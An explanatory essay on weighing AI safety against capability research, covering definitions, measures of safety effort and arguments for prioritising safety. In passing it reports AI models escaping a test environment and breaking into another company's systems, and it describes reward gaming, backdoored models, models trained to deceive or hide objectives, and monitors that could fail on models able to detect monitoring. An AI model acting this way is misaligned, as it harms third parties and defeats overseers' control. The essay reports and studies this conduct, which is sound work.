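# Whether safety research should take priority over capability research, and how safety problems are chosen

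## What are safety research and capability research?

Capability research is work to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more tasks, or to do them better or more cheaply, while safety research is work to make the systems less likely to cause harm. Both need skilled people, money and computers, so a company, university or government that puts more into one usually has less left for the other. Whether safety research should come first is therefore partly a question about budgets. Whoever funds safety research also has to choose which safety problems to support.

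### How developers build and test a model

Developers build nearly all current AI systems with machine learning (ML), in which a system learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They start with a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output for an example with the desired output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Later, in fine-tuning, developers adjust the same weights using a smaller set of chosen examples or people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

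Developers then test the model on cases not in the training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that anyone can use to score and compare models. ImageNet, for instance, is a collection of labelled photographs, and a model's score is the share it labels correctly.

Scores of this kind are weak evidence of how safely a system will behave in cases that nobody tested. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that developers train and test ML systems on particular cases, and that people cannot understand the weights by reading them. So when a system fails, a short patch to the code will not fix it. Testers can also miss abilities that they did not think to look for. OpenAI's GPT-3 language models, for example, became able to do arithmetic as they got larger, although nobody had trained them specifically for it.

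Training, testing and running models all take computing power, which the industry calls compute. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, take a great deal of it. Researchers who study the safety of these models also need a share.

Much of the argument about priorities is about which researchers belong to which field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use "field" to mean any recognisably cohesive community of researchers who study the same subject. They note that a field's borders affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. A project labelled "AI safety" may get money and attention that it would not get without the label.

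### Capability research, safety research and work that is both

Capability research raises what *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls general capabilities, meaning a model's accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and decisions in typical environments. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Hendrycks and Mazeika say "typical" because, by the no free lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well on average across every task that mathematics can define, most of which are meaningless to anyone. "General" can therefore only mean general across the tasks that people care about, such as answering questions or writing code. Enlarging a language model so that it answers more questions correctly is an example of capability research.

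Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, beyond what greater ability would achieve by itself. Without that condition, almost all AI research would qualify. A more accurate medical model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, for example, so any gain in accuracy could be counted as a gain in safety.

Anomaly detection, a recurring example in Hendrycks and Mazeika's guide, shows how the test works. An anomaly detector flags inputs unlike anything in the training data, so that an operator can step in before the system acts on them. Hendrycks and Mazeika compared how well image models detected anomalies with how accurately they classified ImageNet photographs. Among ordinary models, better classifiers were also better detectors, but some methods improved detection with little change in accuracy. A researcher who develops one of those methods adds safety that a more accurate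 classifier alone would not have provided.

Much research is harder to classify. One example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the weights towards the answers people liked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list it among the methods for preventing harm, and it is one way to make a chatbot refuse a request for bomb instructions. But people also like correct and clever answers, and Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that training a model to satisfy such preferences across summarising, question answering and coding may simply make it more capable. They find the same mixture of safety and capability in work on truthfulness, which they split into accuracy (being right), calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty (asserting only what the model "believes"). Accuracy is a general capability, so they think safety researchers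 should concentrate on calibration and honesty.

Capability research can also improve safety. Pretraining makes models more accurate and more robust to some kinds of failure, though few of the people who work on it would call themselves safety researchers.

### A narrower and a broader definition

Even people who accept the distinction disagree about how much research counts as safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues included any ML research meant to make the use of ML "more beneficial", and they emphasized long-term and long-tail risks. Long-tail events are the many kinds of event that are each rare, while a tail risk is a low-probability risk of very large harm. They focused on problems that greater capabilities could make worse or that seemed likely to become harder during the 2020s.

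Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a simpler and broader definition: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes harms of any size, whenever they occur, and research using any method.

Under the 2025 definition, a study that measures whether a face-recognition system makes more errors on darker-skinned people, with a view to reducing those errors, is safety research because it aims to reduce a harm from AI. The 2021 paper places fairness, along with privacy, ethics and policy, in a neighbouring body of work that it "strongly support[s]" but leaves outside its scope. A proposal to license the training of very large models also falls outside that scope because, although it aims to reduce harm, it is not ML research.

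In other cases the 2021 wording is broader, because "more beneficial" covers more than "less harmful". Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, for example, teaching models goals such as giving people the capabilities they need for a good life. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out work that promotes human flourishing without preventing a harm, as well as work on whether those who hold power over AI hold it legitimately.

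Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite the 2021 definition as an instance of the Catastrophic Conception, their term for treating AI safety as exclusively or primarily about catastrophes from future systems. They read "long-tail" as roughly a synonym for "catastrophic". This seems a little harsh, since the 2021 paper's main example of a long tail is an oddly placed stop sign, which might cause one crash, and the paper classes work on all twelve problems in its breakdown as reducing some near-term risk. Still, definitions of safety research do differ in scope, and the difference changes the question of priority. Someone who wants safety research to come first may mean only a few technical problems about powerful future models, or may also mean every effort against bias, surveillance and misinformation.

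### Four areas of safety research

Hendrycks and colleagues divided the technical work into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

Robustness is the ability to withstand rare events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car has to recognise stop signs, which can be tilted, half hidden, lit up on an LED panel, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer, in which case the car should disregard the sign. Each variant is rare, but a car that drives long enough will meet many of them. Attackers also create difficult cases, for example by altering malicious software until an ML detector no longer flags it.

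Monitoring covers how people find out that something is wrong or about to go wrong. It includes checking calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a "70% chance of rain", and listeners then know how far to rely on the number. ML models are often overconfident, so an operator cannot judge when to override them. Monitoring also includes searching for hidden functions. For example, someone could tamper with the training data of a face-recognition lock so that it works normally except that it opens for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

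Alignment concerns the goals that developers build into a system. A video site can count clicks and minutes watched, but it has no comparable measure of whether its viewers are better off. If its engineers train a recommendation system to maximise clicks, the system may become very good at getting clicks while being bad for viewers. In a boat-racing game, one program got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, because the score was only a proxy for what its designers wanted.

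Systemic safety deals with the surroundings in which people use AI. A well-behaved model on an insecure computer is still dangerous if a thief can copy or redirect it, so Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using ML to find and patch insecure code. They also suggested forecasting tools for political leaders, who may have to make decisions about AI in a crisis. Their 2021 description of the severity of automated cyberattacks as speculative is now out of date. Dawn Song, in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, wrote that AI agents can now discover and exploit vulnerabilities in real software.

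The division has a simple logic behind it, which Hendrycks and Mazeika write as an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs show that the terms interact, and are not meant as exact arithmetic. A driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, exposure by choosing safer roads, and vulnerability by wearing a seat belt. In AI, alignment makes the system less hazardous, monitoring reduces people's exposure to its hazards, and robustness makes the system less vulnerable to them. Systemic safety can act on all three terms. The equation also suggests why progress in a single area is not enough. A model with well-chosen goals may still misread an event unlike anything in its training data, and it may still be stolen.

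### How the choice became a public question

For most of its history, the field of AI had little reason to weigh safety against capability, because its systems did not work well enough to be dangerous. An early sign of change was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which was drafted with input from a 2015 conference and first appeared in *AI Magazine* that year. In it, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) wrote that AI research had so far dealt largely with techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and that progress now made it timely to work "not only on making AI more capable" but also on its benefit to society. The paper became the basis of an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures.

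The short-term half of their list ran from unemployment and the legal liability of self-driving cars to computer science questions such as "Did I build the right system?" and "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" They illustrated the difficulty with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely, and meet its formal requirement perfectly. The long-term half dealt with systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

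A year later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) narrowed the subject to five accident-related problems that they considered ready for experiments. The 2015 document had asked for safety work in addition to capability work. Hendrycks and colleagues went further in their 2021 list, writing that safety "must now become a top priority" for a field long occupied with accuracy, speed and scale.

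By 2026 people inside the companies also wanted a way to slow capability development itself. In July the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development if that became necessary. One signatory, John Schulman, had co-written both the 2016 and the 2021 problem lists. On 12 September Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 list and by then chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer sufficient, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within nine hours, while the former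 Trump official David Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

None of these executives proposed stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from late November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, but called a halt to development both infeasible and undesirable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic with that essay.

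## How much research effort goes to safety today?

Five days after Amodei's September essay, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development (R&D) compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Effort can also be measured in papers, people or money. The available counts that give a percentage mostly fall between 2% and 8%, but each measures something different and depends on what counts as safety.

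### Compute

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much R&D AI systems do themselves and how well people oversee the company's AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's reasons for tracking compute, including that it is among the easiest inputs to verify. For the same July week, Anthropic put AI-driven R&D at about 12% of its R&D compute, twice the safety figure. The two figures may overlap because AI agents can also do safety research.

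A week is a short sample, because starting or finishing a large training run in that time changes the share of compute left for everything else. Compute also undercounts research that needs little of it. Probing a small model, or planning how to contain a dangerous one, may take very little computing time, while a single large training run can occupy thousands of chips for months. So safety's share of Anthropic's researchers could be quite different from 6%. The estimate also covers only one company. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. Even with Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta added, the total was probably under half.

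The 6% also depends on how Anthropic sorted its computing jobs, which EconoTimes does not explain. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a system that would count a job as capability work if it brings any gain in capabilities, even if it also helps safety. A company would log the chip time each job used and convert different chips into a common unit. People and AI classifiers would sort the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the result.

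Their worked example, with invented numbers, gives 64% of a company's compute to capability R&D and 4% to other R&D. Another 4% goes to classifiers that detect misuse by customers, and the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the "other R&D" is safety research, safety gets 4% of total compute, or 6% of R&D compute. Counting the misuse classifiers as safety R&D would raise safety's share of R&D compute to 11%, without any change in what the company does.

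Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean towards strictness. They would rather label a harmless project "capabilities" than let a capability project pass as something else. That makes sense for a rule meant to slow companies down, but it will give a lower safety share than counting every project with a safety purpose would. Anthropic said it planned to let independent evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them.

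OpenAI has also published a compute figure, but it is for running a safeguard rather than for research into better ones. In August 2026, OpenAI described a new monitoring system for its riskiest work, introduced after models that it was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. The system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If it covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, for example, the added compute would be about 2% of the total.

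### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could steer AI systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort over that period.

OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by mid-2023. People often shorten this to "20% of OpenAI's compute", which overstates the pledge. If the company's supply later grew tenfold, the promised compute would be only 2% of the new total.

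Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had not explained publicly how it would calculate the 20% or when the team would get it, so outsiders could not track its progress.

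### Published papers

Papers are much easier for outsiders to count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts, and classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
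|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The growth is too large to be an artefact of the method, but the share of research classed as safety depends on how safety is defined. Here, the safety class covers risks from frontier models and from misaligned ones. Fairness and ethics are in a separate class, as are truthfulness, reliability and explainability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which includes any effort to reduce harm from AI, would move many of those papers into safety and raise the share.

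Dean and Larsen's rule would lower the share of papers counted as safety research. Alignment training accounts for 457 of the safety papers, and much of that work also makes models more useful. Excluding all 457 lowers the share for the whole period from 4.2% to 3.4%. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internals to work out how it reaches its answers, accounts for another 657 papers and may also help people design better models. Excluding those too lowers the share to 2.2%. Removing both groups entirely is surely too strict, since plenty of their papers do nothing for capabilities, but it shows that a defensible change of definition can roughly halve the share.

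A conference count also misses workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. It counts a student's first paper the same as one that took a large team two years. The compilers decided against scoring papers for relevance to existential risk because language models judged it poorly and people sometimes disagreed.

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that safety made up about 2% of all AI articles published worldwide between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 30,000 articles. That period ended before most of the growth at the conferences, where safety's share was still only 1.0% in 2022.

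### People and money

Most of the new safety papers come from people outside the organisations usually associated with the field. In 2019, five of the nine conference papers on safety had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers that they could check had one. The list is incomplete, and the compilers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, but adding those would not change the proportions much.

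This makes headcounts hard to interpret. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* adds up the staff of known organisations and estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked in technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Non-technical work such as policy grew from about 100 people to about 500. This method is reasonable for counting people whose job is safety, but it will miss many of the university researchers who wrote the other 804 papers, most of whom probably spend only part of their time on safety.

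Philanthropic money has come largely from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. It is thanked in 120 of the conference papers, while the next most frequent philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, is thanked in ten. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them.

Governments also fund some of the work. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, which aims to develop AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners announced a £15 million fund for alignment research.

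These sums are tiny compared with the industry's. AI investment in 2026 was on track to exceed the yearly output of a top-30 national economy, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting of researchers that May. That is hundreds of billions of dollars. The organisers said they wanted governments and companies to invest enough in safety research for it to keep pace with capabilities.

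The comparison exaggerates the gap. Much of the investment pays for chips and data centres that serve customers rather than for capability research. The grant figures also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which may well be more than all the philanthropy.

### Which safety problems companies study

If companies pay for much of the research, their interests affect which problems get attention. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on reducing large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. It sorts the papers into categories and considers whether each kind of work could improve a company's reputation, make it easier to deal with regulators, or make its products more useful.

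The largest category, with 31 papers, was improving human feedback, which can benefit a company in all three ways. A model trained with such feedback offends fewer users, produces less output that a law might prohibit, and is much more helpful. Interpretability came second with 19 papers. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suspected that the company's history and values might explain this more than commercial incentives do.

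There were ten papers on robustness and nine on safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies. Companies have good reason to develop evaluations because regulators increasingly want them, but they also have a reason to develop ones that their own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought evaluation research could be worth government and philanthropic funding, however much of it companies did.

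They found three kinds of work with few or no papers where they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much stronger:

- **Model organisms of misalignment** (one paper) are simple models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave, much as biologists study a disease in mice. News of such a model could alarm the public and encourage regulation. A company that has shown how its products might be dangerous is also more exposed to a negligence claim if one of them later does harm.
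- **Multi-agent safety** (no papers) deals with harm from interactions between AI systems. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms helped to wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market for a short time. When several developers' systems cause an accident together, it is hard to say who should answer for it, so each developer has less reason to prevent it.
- **Safety by design** (two papers) looks for alternatives to current machine learning that would be safer from the start. It is a long-term bet and would probably not improve the products that companies sell now. Safeguarded AI, the British programme, belongs here.

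The study covers only published papers, and some of the gaps are smaller than they look. The search missed relevant Google DeepMind work on interactions between AI systems, in some cases because the first author worked elsewhere or the title lacked the right keywords. Companies may also leave robustness research unpublished because it could help attackers.

Since 2024 the companies have begun research in some of the empty areas. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was; three succeeded. This is a model organism in the sense Delaney and colleagues meant, so the incentives against such work evidently did not stop Anthropic from doing it.

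AI control has changed even more. It aims to keep a model from doing damage even if its goals are bad, for example by having a trusted model check its work. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it, but they did not list it among the areas that companies would probably keep neglecting. Two years later, OpenAI was accepting a 20% compute overhead for monitoring, a control measure. It did so after an embarrassing breach, which fits Delaney and colleagues' view that companies respond to threats to their reputation.

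The conferences show less of this shift. Since 2019 they have accepted nine papers on control, five on model organisms and 45 on multi-agent safety. Some of the company work may have appeared elsewhere.

### What AI researchers think the share should be

Surveys have asked machine learning researchers whether safety research should get more priority, but have not asked for a percentage. The largest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 they surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. One question asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it did at the time, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". About 70% chose "more" or "much more". The figure was 69% in the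 group's 2022 survey and just under half in 2016.

The result is probably right about the direction of opinion, since a majority this large would remain even with a fair amount of bias in who replied. It is a weaker guide to how much more safety research respondents wanted. The question did not give safety's current share, so one person might have answered "more" believing it to be 1% and another believing it to be 10%. Respondents also did not have to say what should get less. The survey defined safety research broadly, as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and its examples included work on bias as well as on existential risk. A researcher who wanted more fairness research and thought existential risk was a distraction could sincerely have answered "much more".

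The answers also date from a time when 1.5% of conference papers were about safety. That share has since risen more than fivefold, so someone who wanted more safety research in 2023 might be content now.

In a smaller, more recent survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Being concerned about a risk is a weaker commitment than wanting to spend more on reducing it. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. That idea is one of the main arguments for expecting catastrophe, so many of those who agreed were presumably worried for other reasons.

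## What are the arguments for putting safety research first?

There are five main arguments for giving safety research priority, and not all of them assume that AI could cause a catastrophe. They are largely independent, so a reader could reject one and keep the rest. Some support spending more on safety than developers now do, and others support having a protection ready before a particular capability exists.

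### Safety is cheaper to build in than to add

The argument from early design has three steps:

1. Engineers make most of the decisions that determine a system's safety early in its development.
2. Reversing those decisions later is expensive and sometimes impossible.
3. Engineers can make them well only if the relevant safety research already exists.

So the research should come before the systems that need it.

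Hendrycks and colleagues say that about 75% of critical safety decisions come early, citing a 1984 report on aircraft acquisition that F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller wrote for the US Department of Defense. But in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, Fleming and Leveson (2015) cite the same report for 70% to 80%, and then for 80% in a chart. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives 70% to 90%.

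Some of the variation comes from the word "early". Fleming and Leveson mean the concept stage, before engineering requirements exist. NASA also includes the stages in which engineers define the requirements and the overall architecture, so its figure should be higher. All of these figures are shares of decisions, not accidents. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Fleming and Leveson explain how the decisions were counted, and Fleming and Leveson call the figure an estimate, so it is probably an engineers' rule of thumb rather than a measurement.

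The reasoning behind the number is stronger than the number itself. Fleming and Leveson explain that once engineers have settled the basic design, they can make it safer only by adding expensive duplicate parts or excessive margins. People then conclude that safety is inherently expensive, when it was expensive because engineers addressed it late.

This argument applies to some decisions about AI more than others. An aircraft maker cannot move the engines of a finished aircraft without redoing much of the rest. An AI developer can fine-tune a finished model far more cheaply than it can train a new one, and it will usually train a new one before long, so it has frequent chances to correct mistakes. Other choices persist from one model to the next. Developers settled years ago on systems whose weights nobody can understand by reading them, and they still build each new model this way, with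 software, chips and skills developed for such systems. For choices like this, the early period may already be over. If so, the argument now favours research on possible replacements for current machine learning, and on practices that are still new, such as letting teams of AI agents act on their own.

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software, and they expect methods for software not to carry over to ML. If so, a 1984 percentage for aircraft is very weak evidence of the percentage for language models, though they do not apply their point to the aircraft figure themselves.

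Even for aircraft, the drawback of acting early is that engineers know least at the start. Fleming and Leveson cite an early hazard analysis for a new air traffic system that listed "Human error" among the possible causes. Human error is a possible cause in almost any system, so listing it doesn't help a designer decide what to change. AI researchers are in a worse position, since a model can turn out to have abilities its developers did not expect.

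Leveson (2012) raises a more serious objection in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of a book that Hendrycks and colleagues cite alongside the 75% figure. She writes that accidents frequently happen because a safe design becomes unsafe when the system or its surroundings change in ways that violate the assumptions of the original hazard analysis. For example, a chatbot that is safe when it can only produce text may not be safe once its developer connects it to email and a bank account. If many accidents start this way, the case for concentrating effort at the beginning looks weaker.

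But Leveson's remedy includes early work. She wants designers to record their assumptions so that whoever changes the system later can check whether they still hold. Accidents that happen after release are therefore a poor reason to delay safety work, though they are a good reason to continue it after release, and spending the whole safety budget at the design stage would be a mistake.

### Testing takes time

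Suppose that researchers find a promising way to make a model safe. They still have to find out whether it works, and the second argument is about how long that takes:

1. Experts can examine a solution and miss a serious flaw in it.
2. Some flaws come to light only after years of scrutiny or use.
3. A developer cannot make up all of those years by spending more at the end.

So researchers should start on a protection years before anyone has to depend on it.

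Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety solutions need the test of time as well as the approval of experts, and they give an example from mathematics. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that won wide acclaim. Eleven years later, Percy Heawood found that Kempe's method of swapping colours could fail around a region with five neighbours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, with the help of a computer.

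One could object that more reviewers or better tools might replace much of the waiting. Heawood found Kempe's mistake, but a sufficiently suspicious reader could have found it in 1879. Tools for checking proofs have also improved. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner used software to verify every step of a proof of the four-colour theorem, so nobody has to rely on a referee to check it patiently.

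This seems right for mathematics, but it is less convincing for a protection that has to work against hostile people or in changing surroundings, because nobody can list in advance everything it must withstand. The internet began as an academic tool, and its designers did not have safety or security in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues note that after decades of patches, its security is still incomplete and increasingly complex. Checking the design against its original purpose would not have exposed the problem, because openness became a weakness only when strangers and criminals joined the academics.

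The internet also shows the limits of the argument, because it was worth having despite its poor security. A more cautious design might have spread more slowly or lost to a rival. Society withstood the harm from the security mistakes over several decades and learned from them.

Another difficulty is that AI models, unlike theorems, change while researchers are testing ideas about them. A monitoring method might pass five years of tests on models that cannot detect monitoring, then fail on the first model that can. Some of the time spent on testing would then be wasted. The best reply is that research can remain useful after the solution it was meant to support has failed. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem failed, but Heawood used its method to prove that five colours are always enough, and its chains of regions became a basic tool for later work on the theorem. This is a reason to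 start studying early how protections fail. It gives less support to the hope that a method that has passed many years of tests will be reliable on a much more capable model.

### Competing developers will underinvest in safety

The third argument is economic, and its central idea is the public good. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can exclude others. A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, consider whether AI safety is another. The argument runs:

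1. Much safety knowledge is a public good, since a published method protects everyone who uses it and many people who do not.
2. A developer that produces such knowledge pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit.
3. A developer that takes time to apply the knowledge may also fall behind its rivals.

So developers left to compete will do less safety research than is good for society, and probably less than they would themselves prefer.

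In an invented example, five companies could each avoid $4 million in accident losses by using a technique that costs $10 million to develop. Together they would save $20 million, twice the cost. But a company that paid the full cost itself would lose $6 million, while its four rivals got the benefit free. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, which economists call free riding.

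If one of the five were large enough to save $12 million, it would pay for the technique whatever the others did. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this exception using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group", which means those who gain enough from a public good to provide it alone. They have powerful states in mind, but the largest AI companies may sometimes qualify too, which could be part of why these companies publish safety research at all.

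Blomquist and colleagues also point out that parts of safety work are not public goods. Two teams cannot use the same chips at the same time or employ the same researcher full-time. A company or country can keep a testing tool secret, and may want to if the tool would also help others build more capable systems. The public-goods argument is strongest for knowledge that is easy to copy once it is published, such as a method for detecting deception in a model.

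Racing is a separate problem from free riding, and it would remain even if all safety knowledge were freely available, because applying the knowledge takes time. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how racing makes products less safe. When one company cuts its testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, so they cut their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same order as if none of them had cut testing, but all of their products are more dangerous. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth anything to the winner.

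Askell and colleagues concede that the pressure to rush depends on an advantage in being first, which may not exist. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think late entrants usually do better. If being first brings no advantage, companies have much less reason to skimp on testing. They would still free ride, though, since each has a reason to let others pay for shared knowledge.

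Hendrycks and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to illustrate how competition can undermine safety. By their account, Boeing made unsafe design choices to keep pace with its competitors, took shortcuts on safety and put pressure on inspectors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

The most obvious objection to the argument is that customers already pay for reliability. Nobody wants to buy an aircraft that crashes or a chatbot that gives wrong answers, so a company that neglects safety should lose business. Askell and colleagues accept that if markets work well, and both companies and customers know exactly how much harm to expect from a product, companies should invest the right amount in safety. Lawsuits, regulation and concern for reputation also push companies to invest in safety. Drug companies are also in a hurry, yet they have not raced to the bottom on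 safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make these companies bear much of the cost of their failures.

Boeing sold airlines a dangerous aircraft even though airlines are about as well-informed and as concerned about crashes as any customer could be, and aviation has strict regulators. So having customers who care about safety is not enough by itself, and in AI there are at least three further reasons why customers' spending may not lead to the right amount of safety.

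One argument is that buyers know much less than developers about how a neural network will behave. Most buyers cannot judge what it will do in a situation nobody has tested, and its developer may be overconfident about that too.

Another argument is that the harm often falls on someone other than the buyer. When a court buys a biased tool for predicting reoffending, defendants may go to prison because of its predictions. In 2026, OpenAI models that escaped a test broke into another company's systems.

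The size of the possible harm also matters, because a company can lose only what it has. If a company worth $1 billion has a product with a 1% chance of doing $50 billion of damage, the expected damage is $500 million, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. A company that thinks only of profit will spend up to $10 million to remove a risk that society should pay up to $500 million to remove. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that companies may give too little weight to catastrophic failures when their losses are limited to what they can pay.

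The objection therefore holds for ordinary reliability, because companies have good commercial reasons to make chatbots accurate and polite, as their many papers on human feedback suggest. It does not hold for harms that customers cannot see, harms to people who are not customers, or harms too large for a company to pay for. Public or philanthropic money is most likely to add something in these areas.

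The 737 MAX is better evidence that competition makes companies careless than that we need more safety research. Aviation had plenty of safety research when Boeing designed the aircraft, and Boeing mainly failed to use what engineers already knew, which suggests that the remedy is better enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably reply that research makes enforcement easier. If safe methods are cheap and ready to use, companies save less by taking shortcuts, and regulators can set higher, more specific and less intrusive standards. Regulators also cannot require tests that nobody has invented, which is still the situation in much of AI safety but was not in aircraft safety.

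### One more researcher adds more in a less crowded field

The fourth argument concerns individuals choosing a career and funders choosing whom to support. It can be right even if society as a whole should spend much more on capability than on safety, since it is only about where the next person should go:

1. Researchers tend to take up the most promising ideas first, so each extra person in a field usually adds less than the one before.
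2. Far more people work on capability than on safety.
3. Safety problems are important enough, and tractable enough, for the difference in crowding to decide the matter.

So the next researcher will usually do more good in safety.

A simple model shows roughly how the size of a field affects the value of one more researcher. Suppose the value of a field's research grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that each doubling adds the same amount. If *n* people work in a field of importance *V*, one more person adds roughly *V*/*n*. If safety research had a tenth as many people as capability research, a newcomer would add ten times as much to it, other things being equal. Capability research would have to be more than ten times as important for the newcomer to do more good there.

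This also means that the argument weakens as safety research grows. The leading machine learning conferences had about 300 other papers for every safety paper in 2019, and 11 in 2026. If papers are a fair stand-in for people, and *V* has not changed, safety's advantage from being less crowded is about 27 times smaller than it was in 2019. These ratios are rough because the other papers include many that are neither safety nor capability research, but the direction is clear.

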